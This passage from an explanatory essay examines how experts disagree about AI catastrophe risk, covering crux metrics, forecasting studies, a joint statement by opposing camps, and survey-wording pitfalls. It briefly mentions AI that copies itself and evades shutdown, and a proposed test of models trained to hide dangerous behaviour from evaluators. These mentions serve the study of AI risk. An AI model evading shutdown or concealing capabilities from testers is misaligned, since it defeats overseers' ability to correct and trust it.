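The first bracket is the average of A's two conditional forecasts, which must equal A's present forecast of 20%. The second is B's present forecast of 2%. The expected gap is therefore still 18 points, whatever the crux is about. For example, if both give the crux 50%, A might forecast 36% and 4%, and B might forecast 3% and 1%. They would end up either 33 or 3 points apart, which averages 18. If the crux could put B above A, the expected gap would be larger, because the formula counts a reversed gap as negative although it is still a disagreement.

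Two experts who assign the same probability to an event could both learn a lot from whether it happens, but they can't expect the outcome to bring their views closer together. To narrow their disagreement, they should look for events that they predict differently.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, rank possible cruxes by two measures. The value of information is how much one person should expect the answer to change their own forecast. If u is the person's overall forecast, c the probability they give the crux, and u₁ and u₀ their forecasts if it does and doesn't happen, this formula reproduces the researchers' worked examples:

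Value of information = H(u) − [c × H(u₁) + (1 − c) × H(u₀)]

H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 for someone who is sure of the answer and highest for someone who thinks the chances are 50%. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would provide H(u), the most that anyone could learn, so the researchers also express each crux as a percentage of that maximum. The invented crux would give A about 5% of the maximum and B about 13%.

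The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. It is positive for a convergent crux, which should bring them closer, and negative for a divergent one, which should push them apart. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They combine the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 40% for A and B instead of 45%.

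### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute applied these ideas to AI in April and May 2023, following up a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade one another. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that humanity never recovers from.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

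Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then suggested cruxes. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion turned combative. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four questions for forecasts of about an hour with written reasons. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

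The median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned forecast went from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about five points, but little of that came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after GPT-4's release, and one gave no reason. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that stops short of it. Only the sixth cited evidence, saying they better understood how often other species died out after humans arose. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how far the forecasts would have moved if the 22 participants had only read the news for eight weeks.

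### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, including that the groups didn't understand each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. For instance, both groups reported that sceptics think killing every human is hard and would require many separate things to go wrong. The researchers call the match moderate evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation.

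It is only moderate because they left out part of the first step. They judged for themselves whether the summaries matched, and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group. Still, people who can list their opponents' main arguments after dozens of hours are unlikely to change their minds when they hear those arguments again.

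The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of their disagreement about 2100. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions, with each group's forecast of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
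| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for at least six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
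| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

The groups disagreed most about whether the US would make testing mandatory, which the concerned group thought likely and the sceptics unlikely. But each group's median forecast of catastrophe would stay the same whether or not it did. Two experts at a hearing could therefore argue about whether such a law will pass without addressing why they disagree about the danger.

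These experts may still think mandatory testing is useful. The researchers didn't ask them to judge each policy in isolation, as Karger and colleagues did in their later survey of economists, so most participants also considered what a new law would reveal about the state of AI. A law could reduce the risk but also be a bad sign, and the two effects could cancel out. The pause may instead be a good sign, since countries that can enforce one together are probably cooperating in other ways too.

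The evidence better supported the explanation that the groups had different long-run expectations. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely.

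The last explanation was that the groups differ in how they think about the future in general. Most sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the fate of the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was human extinction, while the concerned participants thought it was human survival alongside something smarter. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it remains largely untested because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't analyse these differences in detail.

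### The best shared crux

For the best convergent crux, participants predicted whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. This question would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a pair they call Yael, who is concerned, and Blake, a sceptic:

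| | Yael | Blake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities (Yael 31.5% likely, Blake 15%) | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The disagreement grows by almost eight points if the evaluators find these abilities and shrinks by 3.5 if they don't. Both members of the pair think the evaluators probably won't find them, so the gap should narrow slightly. The researchers put the expected gap at 21.48 points, 5.35% less than now. That percentage comes from their logarithmic scale, and they seem to have applied it directly to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps by the pair's combined 22% probability that the evaluators find the abilities gives about 21.7, a reduction of one point. By either calculation, the best shared crux removes about 5% of the disagreement.

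It would do so mainly by reassuring the concerned group. The median sceptic would raise their forecast tenfold if the evaluators found these abilities, but gives that a 1% chance. Arithmetic limits how much any question could be expected to change a forecast. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

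Participants in the same group also interpreted the same event differently. Some concerned participants would be more worried if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that people were testing models carefully enough to find this out. If two experts draw opposite conclusions from the same test result, regulators can't count on that result to settle their disagreement.

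The question about the five alignment researchers was the strongest divergent crux. Most sceptics would ignore a change of mind by these researchers. The concerned participants would be much less worried if the researchers lowered their estimates, and more worried if the estimates stayed the same, which is more likely. For each group, the most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The study team thinks participants were treating such a change as a sign that important evidence had appeared, rather than planning to copy their peers. Even so, a legislator who wants to win over both groups would probably have to persuade two sets of authorities.

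The essay *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* praises the project as the best of its kind but objects that its cruxes don't help readers revise their own model of the world. The objection is fair for the 33 quick forecasts, which came with only brief reasons. The participants' longer arguments are more useful because they show which step in the reasoning each side rejects.

Better cruxes may exist, even though the best one found had a small effect. Nobody asked participants how they would react if several surprising events happened together, which might change their views much more than any single event. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute also says that fewer participants, more time and in-person meetings might work better.

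### Forecasts for the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in people's average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median forecasts for at least one of these outcomes were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
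|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The final row gives the overall risk as 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Each row is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. Adding the first three rows gives 39% for the concerned group and almost 40% for the sceptics. By either calculation, the groups expect roughly similar amounts of harm in the long run and disagree mostly about when it will come. The sceptics were slightly more pessimistic about one danger before 2100, giving a 4% chance to a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, compared with 2% in the concerned group.

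A dispute about timing still affects policy, since a legislator who expects the danger in 2150 can wait for better evidence. But the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 is not small. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. If many sceptics agree, the two groups might support the same law even though their forecasts of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100. The project collected forecasts rather than views on laws, so it can't show whether they would.

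### A joint statement from two opposing camps

Another group of opponents did discuss policy, after failing to find any cruxes. In April 2025, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. They later devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why it's hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views.

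In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none, according to notes published with their joint statement in Asterisk magazine. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who belonged to neither team, wrote the first draft of the statement from his conversations with both. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

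The result, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, has 11 points. The first five are mostly forecasts. The other six concern policy:

- Alignment, the problem of getting AI to act in line with human values and expectations, is unsolved. It needs more research, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.
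- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training. Whistleblowers and independent researchers need better protection.
- Governments should build up the technical expertise to follow AI development and evaluate models, especially where national security is involved.
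- The spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, though nobody should force AI into everything as fast as possible.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. Governments should watch for it, and companies should quickly make public what their AI can do and what has gone wrong.

This is stronger evidence of agreement than most joint texts provide. Five named people approved every sentence, whereas contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* are covered by a disclaimer. The five also hold such different views of the future that a policy they all accept probably doesn't depend on who is right about the speed of AI progress. But they are only five people, and none is a company executive who would have to comply with the rules or a regulator who would have to enforce them.

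The points are also about as general as the survey statements that nearly everyone endorsed. Kapoor and colleagues set no compute threshold, name no enforcer and mention no penalty. They want developers to release detailed reports on why they consider their systems safe, which would support part of the professor's thirty-day filing. They don't say whether an agency could then stop a release, which is what the professor and the engineer disagree about.

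Some of the agreement also depends on AI staying roughly as it is. The *AI 2027* team thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems once someone has rigorously shown them to be safe. It also expects ordinary controls to fail as AI becomes far more capable than people, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in controls other than alignment. The consensus on critical systems could therefore break down when AI becomes capable enough to run them.

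The two teams also skipped the last steps of an adversarial collaboration. They didn't name an event that would change either side's views or forecast how much it would change them. They wrote that they were still working together on ways to tell which of the two futures was coming true.

### What past collaborators report

Other fields, mainly psychology and economics, have more experience with the method. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 collaborations and got replies from 29, covering 13 of the collaborations. About 34% of respondents said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

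The 34% is probably higher than the share who changed their own minds, because participants were asked whether "either of you" had shifted, and some who reported a change thought their opponent had shifted more. Nobody reported that the results favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't shifted enough. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but become a little more open.

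Most collaborators found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because they had to agree on every choice of method in advance, but most also thought the result was better than their other papers. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. Conflicts were usually minor or absent. The collaborators recommended choosing an opponent who is willing to learn, bringing in a neutral arbiter, involving junior researchers with less invested in either theory, and writing everything down before the study starts.

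Isch and colleagues' respondents are the people most likely to speak well of adversarial collaboration. None had abandoned a collaboration, and every respondent's project had led to a publication or was close to one. Tetlock and Clark have also promoted the method in earlier papers, and Tetlock worked on the 2023 project on AI risk.

Both also worked on a more recent collaboration in which the two sides did move closer. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a set of photographs, and specifically about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the photographs is also a minority where they live. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), used language models to extract each side's claims, identify where they conflicted and propose experiments. Researchers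 from both sides then refined the designs and ran two preregistered experiments. People overestimated more when the faces belonged to a local minority, and after seeing the results, the two sides became more similar in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

The researchers didn't compare this collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so the language models may have contributed little. Such models might still save time in AI policy, where each side's claims are scattered across papers, blog posts and testimony, if both sides trusted the model.

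The convergence probably owes more to the question, which two experiments could answer. The 2023 participants were arguing about an event that might not happen before 2100, and their best crux won't have an answer until 2030 unless evaluators find the abilities sooner. Adversarial collaborators in AI policy would do better to start with a part of their dispute they can test now. The professor and the engineer, for example, disagree about how many dangerous models would pass a safety test. They could ask a third party to train some models to hide dangerous behaviour, mix them with ordinary ones, and give them all to outside testers. Beforehand, the professor and the engineer would each write down how many of the dangerous models they expect the testers to catch, and how many misses would lead the professor to give up on the licence or the engineer to accept it.

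## Telling disagreements about words from disagreements about substance

Opponents who correct each other's summaries will catch some of the words they use differently, but they will miss the ones that neither thinks to question. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a more systematic check, the method of elimination, in *Verbal Disputes*. Two people stop using the word they may be arguing over and see whether they can still state a disagreement.

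### Banning the word

Chalmers starts from a story by William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so once people choose a meaning they have nothing left to argue about.

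Suppose the professor from the earlier example says a new model is safe and the engineer says it isn't. They stop using the word "safe" and look for a claim they still disagree about. Both accept that the model refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons. But the engineer thinks a determined person could get past the refusals within a week, and the professor doubts it.

They then check whether this new disagreement is part of the old one. By Chalmers's rule of thumb, it is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead them to agree about "safe". If so, their dispute was at least partly about substance, and they could try to settle the new disagreement by paying someone to attack the model for a week. If they agreed on every fact about the model, and on whether the company should release it, they would be arguing only about the word. The replacement sentence can also be ambiguous,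 since "get past" might mean obtaining one harmful answer or finding a method that always works. In that case they ban that phrase too and repeat the procedure.

A variant helps with disputes about what something is by giving each definition its own name. Suppose one person defines AGI as AI that can do any office job, and another defines it as AI that outperforms the best scientists. They call these AGI-1 and AGI-2, and each person predicts when both will arrive. If both expect AGI-1 in 2028 and AGI-2 in 2032, their argument about when AGI will arrive was only about what "AGI" means.

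The result applies only to the people who took the test, because another pair might use "safe" in the same sense and disagree about the refusals. The test also fails when people have no other words for their disagreement. If the professor and the engineer agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the company ought to release the model, banning "ought", "should" and "acceptable" would leave them unable to state a real dispute. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion.

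Some verbal disputes matter. If a law requires a licence for "high-risk" models, a court has to decide what the phrase covers, and companies will gain or lose depending on the answer. Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the people in a merely verbal dispute should declare it over, so wrongly calling a dispute verbal could end an argument they needed to have.

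### How researchers fix a meaning

Researchers can't have hundreds of survey respondents question one another in pairs, so they try to remove ambiguity in other ways. The simplest is to give respondents definitions. Saeri and colleagues showed their Delphi panel a standard definition of each of the 24 risks and put definitions of the groups and sectors in pop-up notes.

Definitions help only if they cover the point in doubt and people read them. One expert asked for a new category for people such as loan applicants, who don't use a bank's AI system but suffer from its decisions. The list already had "affected stakeholders", defined in almost those terms. Another expert asked what researchers were measuring harm against. For example, some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. The expert wondered whether to count all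 the resulting deaths or compare them with the deaths under the most likely alternative, which might be a blood test that some patients' insurance wouldn't cover.

Think-aloud pilots can find such problems earlier. Test respondents explain what they think each question means as they fill in the questionnaire. Six experts did this for the Delphi study and objected that $10 billion in losses was too low a threshold for "catastrophic", because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. A pilot with six people is good at finding a badly placed threshold, but it has only about a one-in-four chance of including anyone who makes a mistake that 5% of experts make.

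Researchers can also clarify a question and ask it again, as the later rounds of a Delphi study allow. One Delphi expert explained that they had understood an item on unreliable AI as asking who should match a system to its use. They still held the companies deploying the system mainly responsible, but raised their rating for developers, who fail to explain what their systems can do.

Grace's *FAQ* describes another check, used in the survey of AI researchers that she leads. Her team tests questions with think-aloud pilots, then gives random groups of respondents different versions of some questions. If the answers barely change, the wording probably isn't producing them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2023 survey used three versions of a question about human extinction, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%.

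### What "catastrophe" includes

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster range from less than 0.1% to 62%, depending on the study. The table lists some of the main estimates. Grace and colleagues' paper also gives the figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Who answered | What has to happen | By when | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of other kinds, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | No new precautions | 21.5% (average) |
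| Same panel | Same | 2030 | Pragmatic mitigations | 12% (average) |
| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% (median) |
| LEAP experts | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Slow / rapid AI progress | 0.08% / 1% (median) |
| LEAP experts | Same | 2050 | Slow / rapid | 1% / 5% (median) |
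| LEAP experts | Same | 2100 | Slow / rapid | 2% / 10% (median) |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date, or within 100 years | None | 5% or 10% (median) |
| AI experts / superforecasters in 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% / 0.38% (median) |

The LEAP forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, show the effect of a definition most clearly because the same panel answered both questions in the same weeks. For 2050, the experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance and the death of a tenth of humanity a 1% to 5% chance. The stricter definition lowers the estimate by a factor of 12 to 62, depending on how fast AI improves.

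The forecasts also depend on the date and the scenario. With the definition and the panel unchanged, moving the date from 2030 to 2100 raises the forecast for a slow-progress world 25-fold. Assuming rapid instead of slow progress raises the 2030 forecast about twelvefold and the later ones fivefold. A legislator who compares 21.5% with 0.08% is comparing forecasts that differ in definition, assumption and panel.

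The Delphi study and LEAP's question about the smaller event look easier to compare, since both use a figure of $100 billion. LEAP's experts thought that if the event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of it happening at all gives about 15%. Any event that meets the Delphi threshold, by killing more than a million people or costing more than $100 billion, would also meet LEAP's definition, so LEAP's estimate should be higher than the Delphi panel's. Instead it is lower than the Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities alone.

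Part of the explanation may be that LEAP's experts considered a single event, while the Delphi panel considered harm over five years. An expert who added up five years of cybercrime losses at the 2025 level, and attributed nearly all of them to AI, would reach $100 billion. A single attack would have to do almost five times as much damage as all the cybercrime reported in 2025 to reach that figure. Some panelists did consider total harm, including one who, when rating discrimination, doubted that sensible precautions could keep the cost below $20 billion a year.

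The Delphi panel's definition of "catastrophic" also covered more kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues listed ten, including damage to privacy, democracy and civil rights, and a total surveillance state would count even if nobody died. They acknowledge that the severity levels may not match across the ten kinds, and that "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their figures are also averages, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, while LEAP's are medians.

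These differences could account for a gap of a few points. Or the Delphi panel may simply have been more worried. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such surveys, and who rate only the risks they know about, may be unusually concerned. Asking both panels how likely a single AI-related event is to kill more than a million people by the end of 2030 would help separate these explanations. Neither questionnaire included that question.

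The term "AI-related" needs the same care. LEAP's experts also forecast the risk of catastrophe from any cause, and in a scenario of rapid AI progress the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others thought the routes without AI were also large risks. If terrorists planned an attack with a chatbot and then released an engineered virus, two experts could agree on how likely that was and how much the chatbot would help, but disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe, and that part of their dispute would be about words.

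Different definitions therefore explain most of the gap between LEAP's 62% and the forecasts of 5% or less, but not why people disagree when they answer the same question. In 2022, for example, AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The definition can also change which group seems more worried. For LEAP's smaller event, the median superforecaster gave 70%, slightly more than the experts, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

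### Questions that respondents misread

One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was "AI welfare and rights", which concerns how people treat AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the study's ten harm categories covered harm to an AI system, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. The list of groups that could be vulnerable also left out AI systems.

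As a result, when the experts rated who was responsible for addressing the risk, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. One thought that there was almost certainly nothing to worry about, but also that if AI systems could suffer, the harm might far exceed that of factory farming. Another thought current systems very probably don't matter morally and worried about the bad decisions people might make if they believed otherwise. A third rated only the developers of general-purpose AI as vulnerable, because they would bear responsibility for creating a conscious being.

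Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. But they counted it in the finding that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. It would have been clearer to ask separately how likely people are to cause AI systems to suffer, and how likely people are to seriously harm one another because they wrongly believe AI systems can suffer.

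The first LEAP report, by Murphy and colleagues, wrongly stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked experts to forecast what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote, for example, may have a 90% chance of winning.

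The pseudonymous writer titotal then worked through the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The report's main text presented the result as the chance of rapid progress, a footnote described it as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked for the share of the panel that would choose it. Someone with consistent beliefs could give a different number for each of these.

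Take two invented forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it comes and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is:

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24%

The second gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't come:

0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23%

Their answers are almost identical, although the first thinks rapid progress four times as likely as the second does. The share equals the probability only for someone who expects the whole panel to recognise the right scenario. Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. One superforecaster on the panel admitted having misread the question, and titotal concluded that nobody could be sure which question people had answered.

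The institute corrected the report within a few weeks. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The researchers defended the question because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. They added that their main findings didn't depend on this question, one of 18. Both points are reasonable, but the 23% still isn't the probability of the "rapid" scenario. titotal suggests asking experts directly for the chance of each scenario, then how they think the panel will vote. The researchers could report the first answer and score the second.

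Grace and colleagues found an even larger effect in their 2023 survey, which randomly assigned AI researchers to one of two descriptions of the same development. One group predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other predicted "full automation of labor", meaning machines can do the same for every occupation. Both groups were to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

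An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Yet in all three surveys that asked about both, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the forecast for jobs was more than 60 years later than the forecast for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the group that read about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group that read about occupations first made predictions for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The forecasts are now old, but the gap between them is a reason to be wary of any single date for "human-level AI".

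Even when a term's definition is fixed, the form in which people answer can change the result. Respondents who gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave its chance by certain years implied 34 years. Bouchard mentions a more extreme case from an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Those who gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million. An author of the LEAP report replied that this was a known difficulty in measuring very small probabilities, not a result of the question's phrasing. Under either explanation, a better definition of "extinction" wouldn't close the gap between the two medians.

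### Unfamiliar terms

Experts may also disagree because some of them don't know the terms that others use. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111, mostly academics in machine learning. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each safety idea or had only heard of it.

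| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem: getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of systems with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

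The share was 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and about 40% for the two most specialised machine-learning ideas.

People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

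The evidence for that explanation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, and worry may lead people to read the literature rather than reading it making them worry. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they knew the terms best and worried most. Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about AI or other new technologies, and opinions hardly changed.

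People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most didn't know the phrase. Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had even heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A survey that replaced each technical term with a plain sentence would measure people's beliefs rather than their familiarity with the literature.

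### Agreement that is only verbal

Chalmers points out that people can also seem to agree only because they understand a word differently. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Those two answers are consistent, since a risk can deserve concern and still be exaggerated. But the 77% includes people who want much more work on catastrophic risks and people who think the subject already gets too much attention.

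Experts on the Delphi panel similarly differed over what "pragmatic mitigations" meant. In the pilot, test respondents took the phrase to mean realistic measures for the near future, so the researchers thought people understood it. But the panel's comments show that experts had different ideas of what was realistic. For AI systems that pursue their own goals, one expert thought much of the benefit would come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to improve their internal security. Others suggested research on human values and keeping people in command. On average, the panel expected pragmatic mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe from such systems from about 17% to 9%. A legislator who supports research funding and opposes a slowdown might quote that figure without knowing that it includes the expected effect of a slowdown.

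"Human oversight" is another phrase that few people would oppose. One Delphi expert listed it as a remedy for discrimination and another as a remedy for unreliable systems, but neither said in their comment what the human would do. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess 10,000 loan applications a day. It needs more than 100 full-time staff if someone spends five minutes checking each decision, but only one if an auditor looks at a sample every month. Two experts could both support "human oversight of lending" while favouring rules that differ a hundredfold in cost.

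Even a Policy Delphi can miss this problem, because a proposal that everyone rates 5 may get no discussion. The method of elimination works here too. Without using the word "oversight", the professor and the engineer would each write down what the bank must do, then decide whether they could accept the other's version. A survey could list the two versions after the general statement and ask respondents which they would accept. If 95% endorse the general statement but only 40% accept any one version, the legislator has agreement on a goal but not on a rule.

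Vague wording can still help people announce a shared aim before they work out the details. It causes trouble when it is copied into a law unchanged, because an inspector at the bank would have to decide whether one auditor is enough.

### Disputes that survive

Some disagreements remain even after everyone agrees on what the words mean. Field defined AGI for his respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They still disagreed about whether existing machine-learning methods could produce it. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. This disagreement is empirical, and continued progress with those methods could settle it.

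The dispute between sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was also about substance, since both groups forecast the same carefully defined catastrophe. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of harms over a thousand years, but to the extent that they disagree about timing, they still disagree about facts.

LEAP's forecasters had another empirical disagreement about events that kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before things got that bad, while others were less confident. Redefining "catastrophe" can't settle this disagreement, but asking both groups which disasters would prompt which laws might at least produce forecasts that someone can check.

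Other disputes that survive are about values. Saeri and colleagues' panel disagreed about who is responsible when a chatbot produces hate speech or pornography. One expert thought others were underestimating the role of users, who usually push the system into producing such content. Another emphasised the developers of specialised systems, because they choose the training data and the filters. The two could accept each other's facts, since users do ask for such content and better filters would block more of it. If they banned the word "responsible", they could still argue about who should pay a fine. If they also banned "should", they could no longer state their disagreement, but a legislator drafting the law would still have to decide whom to fine.

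## How far the results can be trusted

Suppose a panel's members understand "licence" in the same sense, the researchers fixed the consensus threshold before they saw any answers, and 90% of the panel support the proposal. A legislator still needs to know whether a different panel would have given the same answer, whether these experts will give it again next year, and whether the predictions behind their support will come true. A panel can do well on one of these and badly on another, just as economists could agree about growth for a decade and be wrong throughout.

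### Who answers

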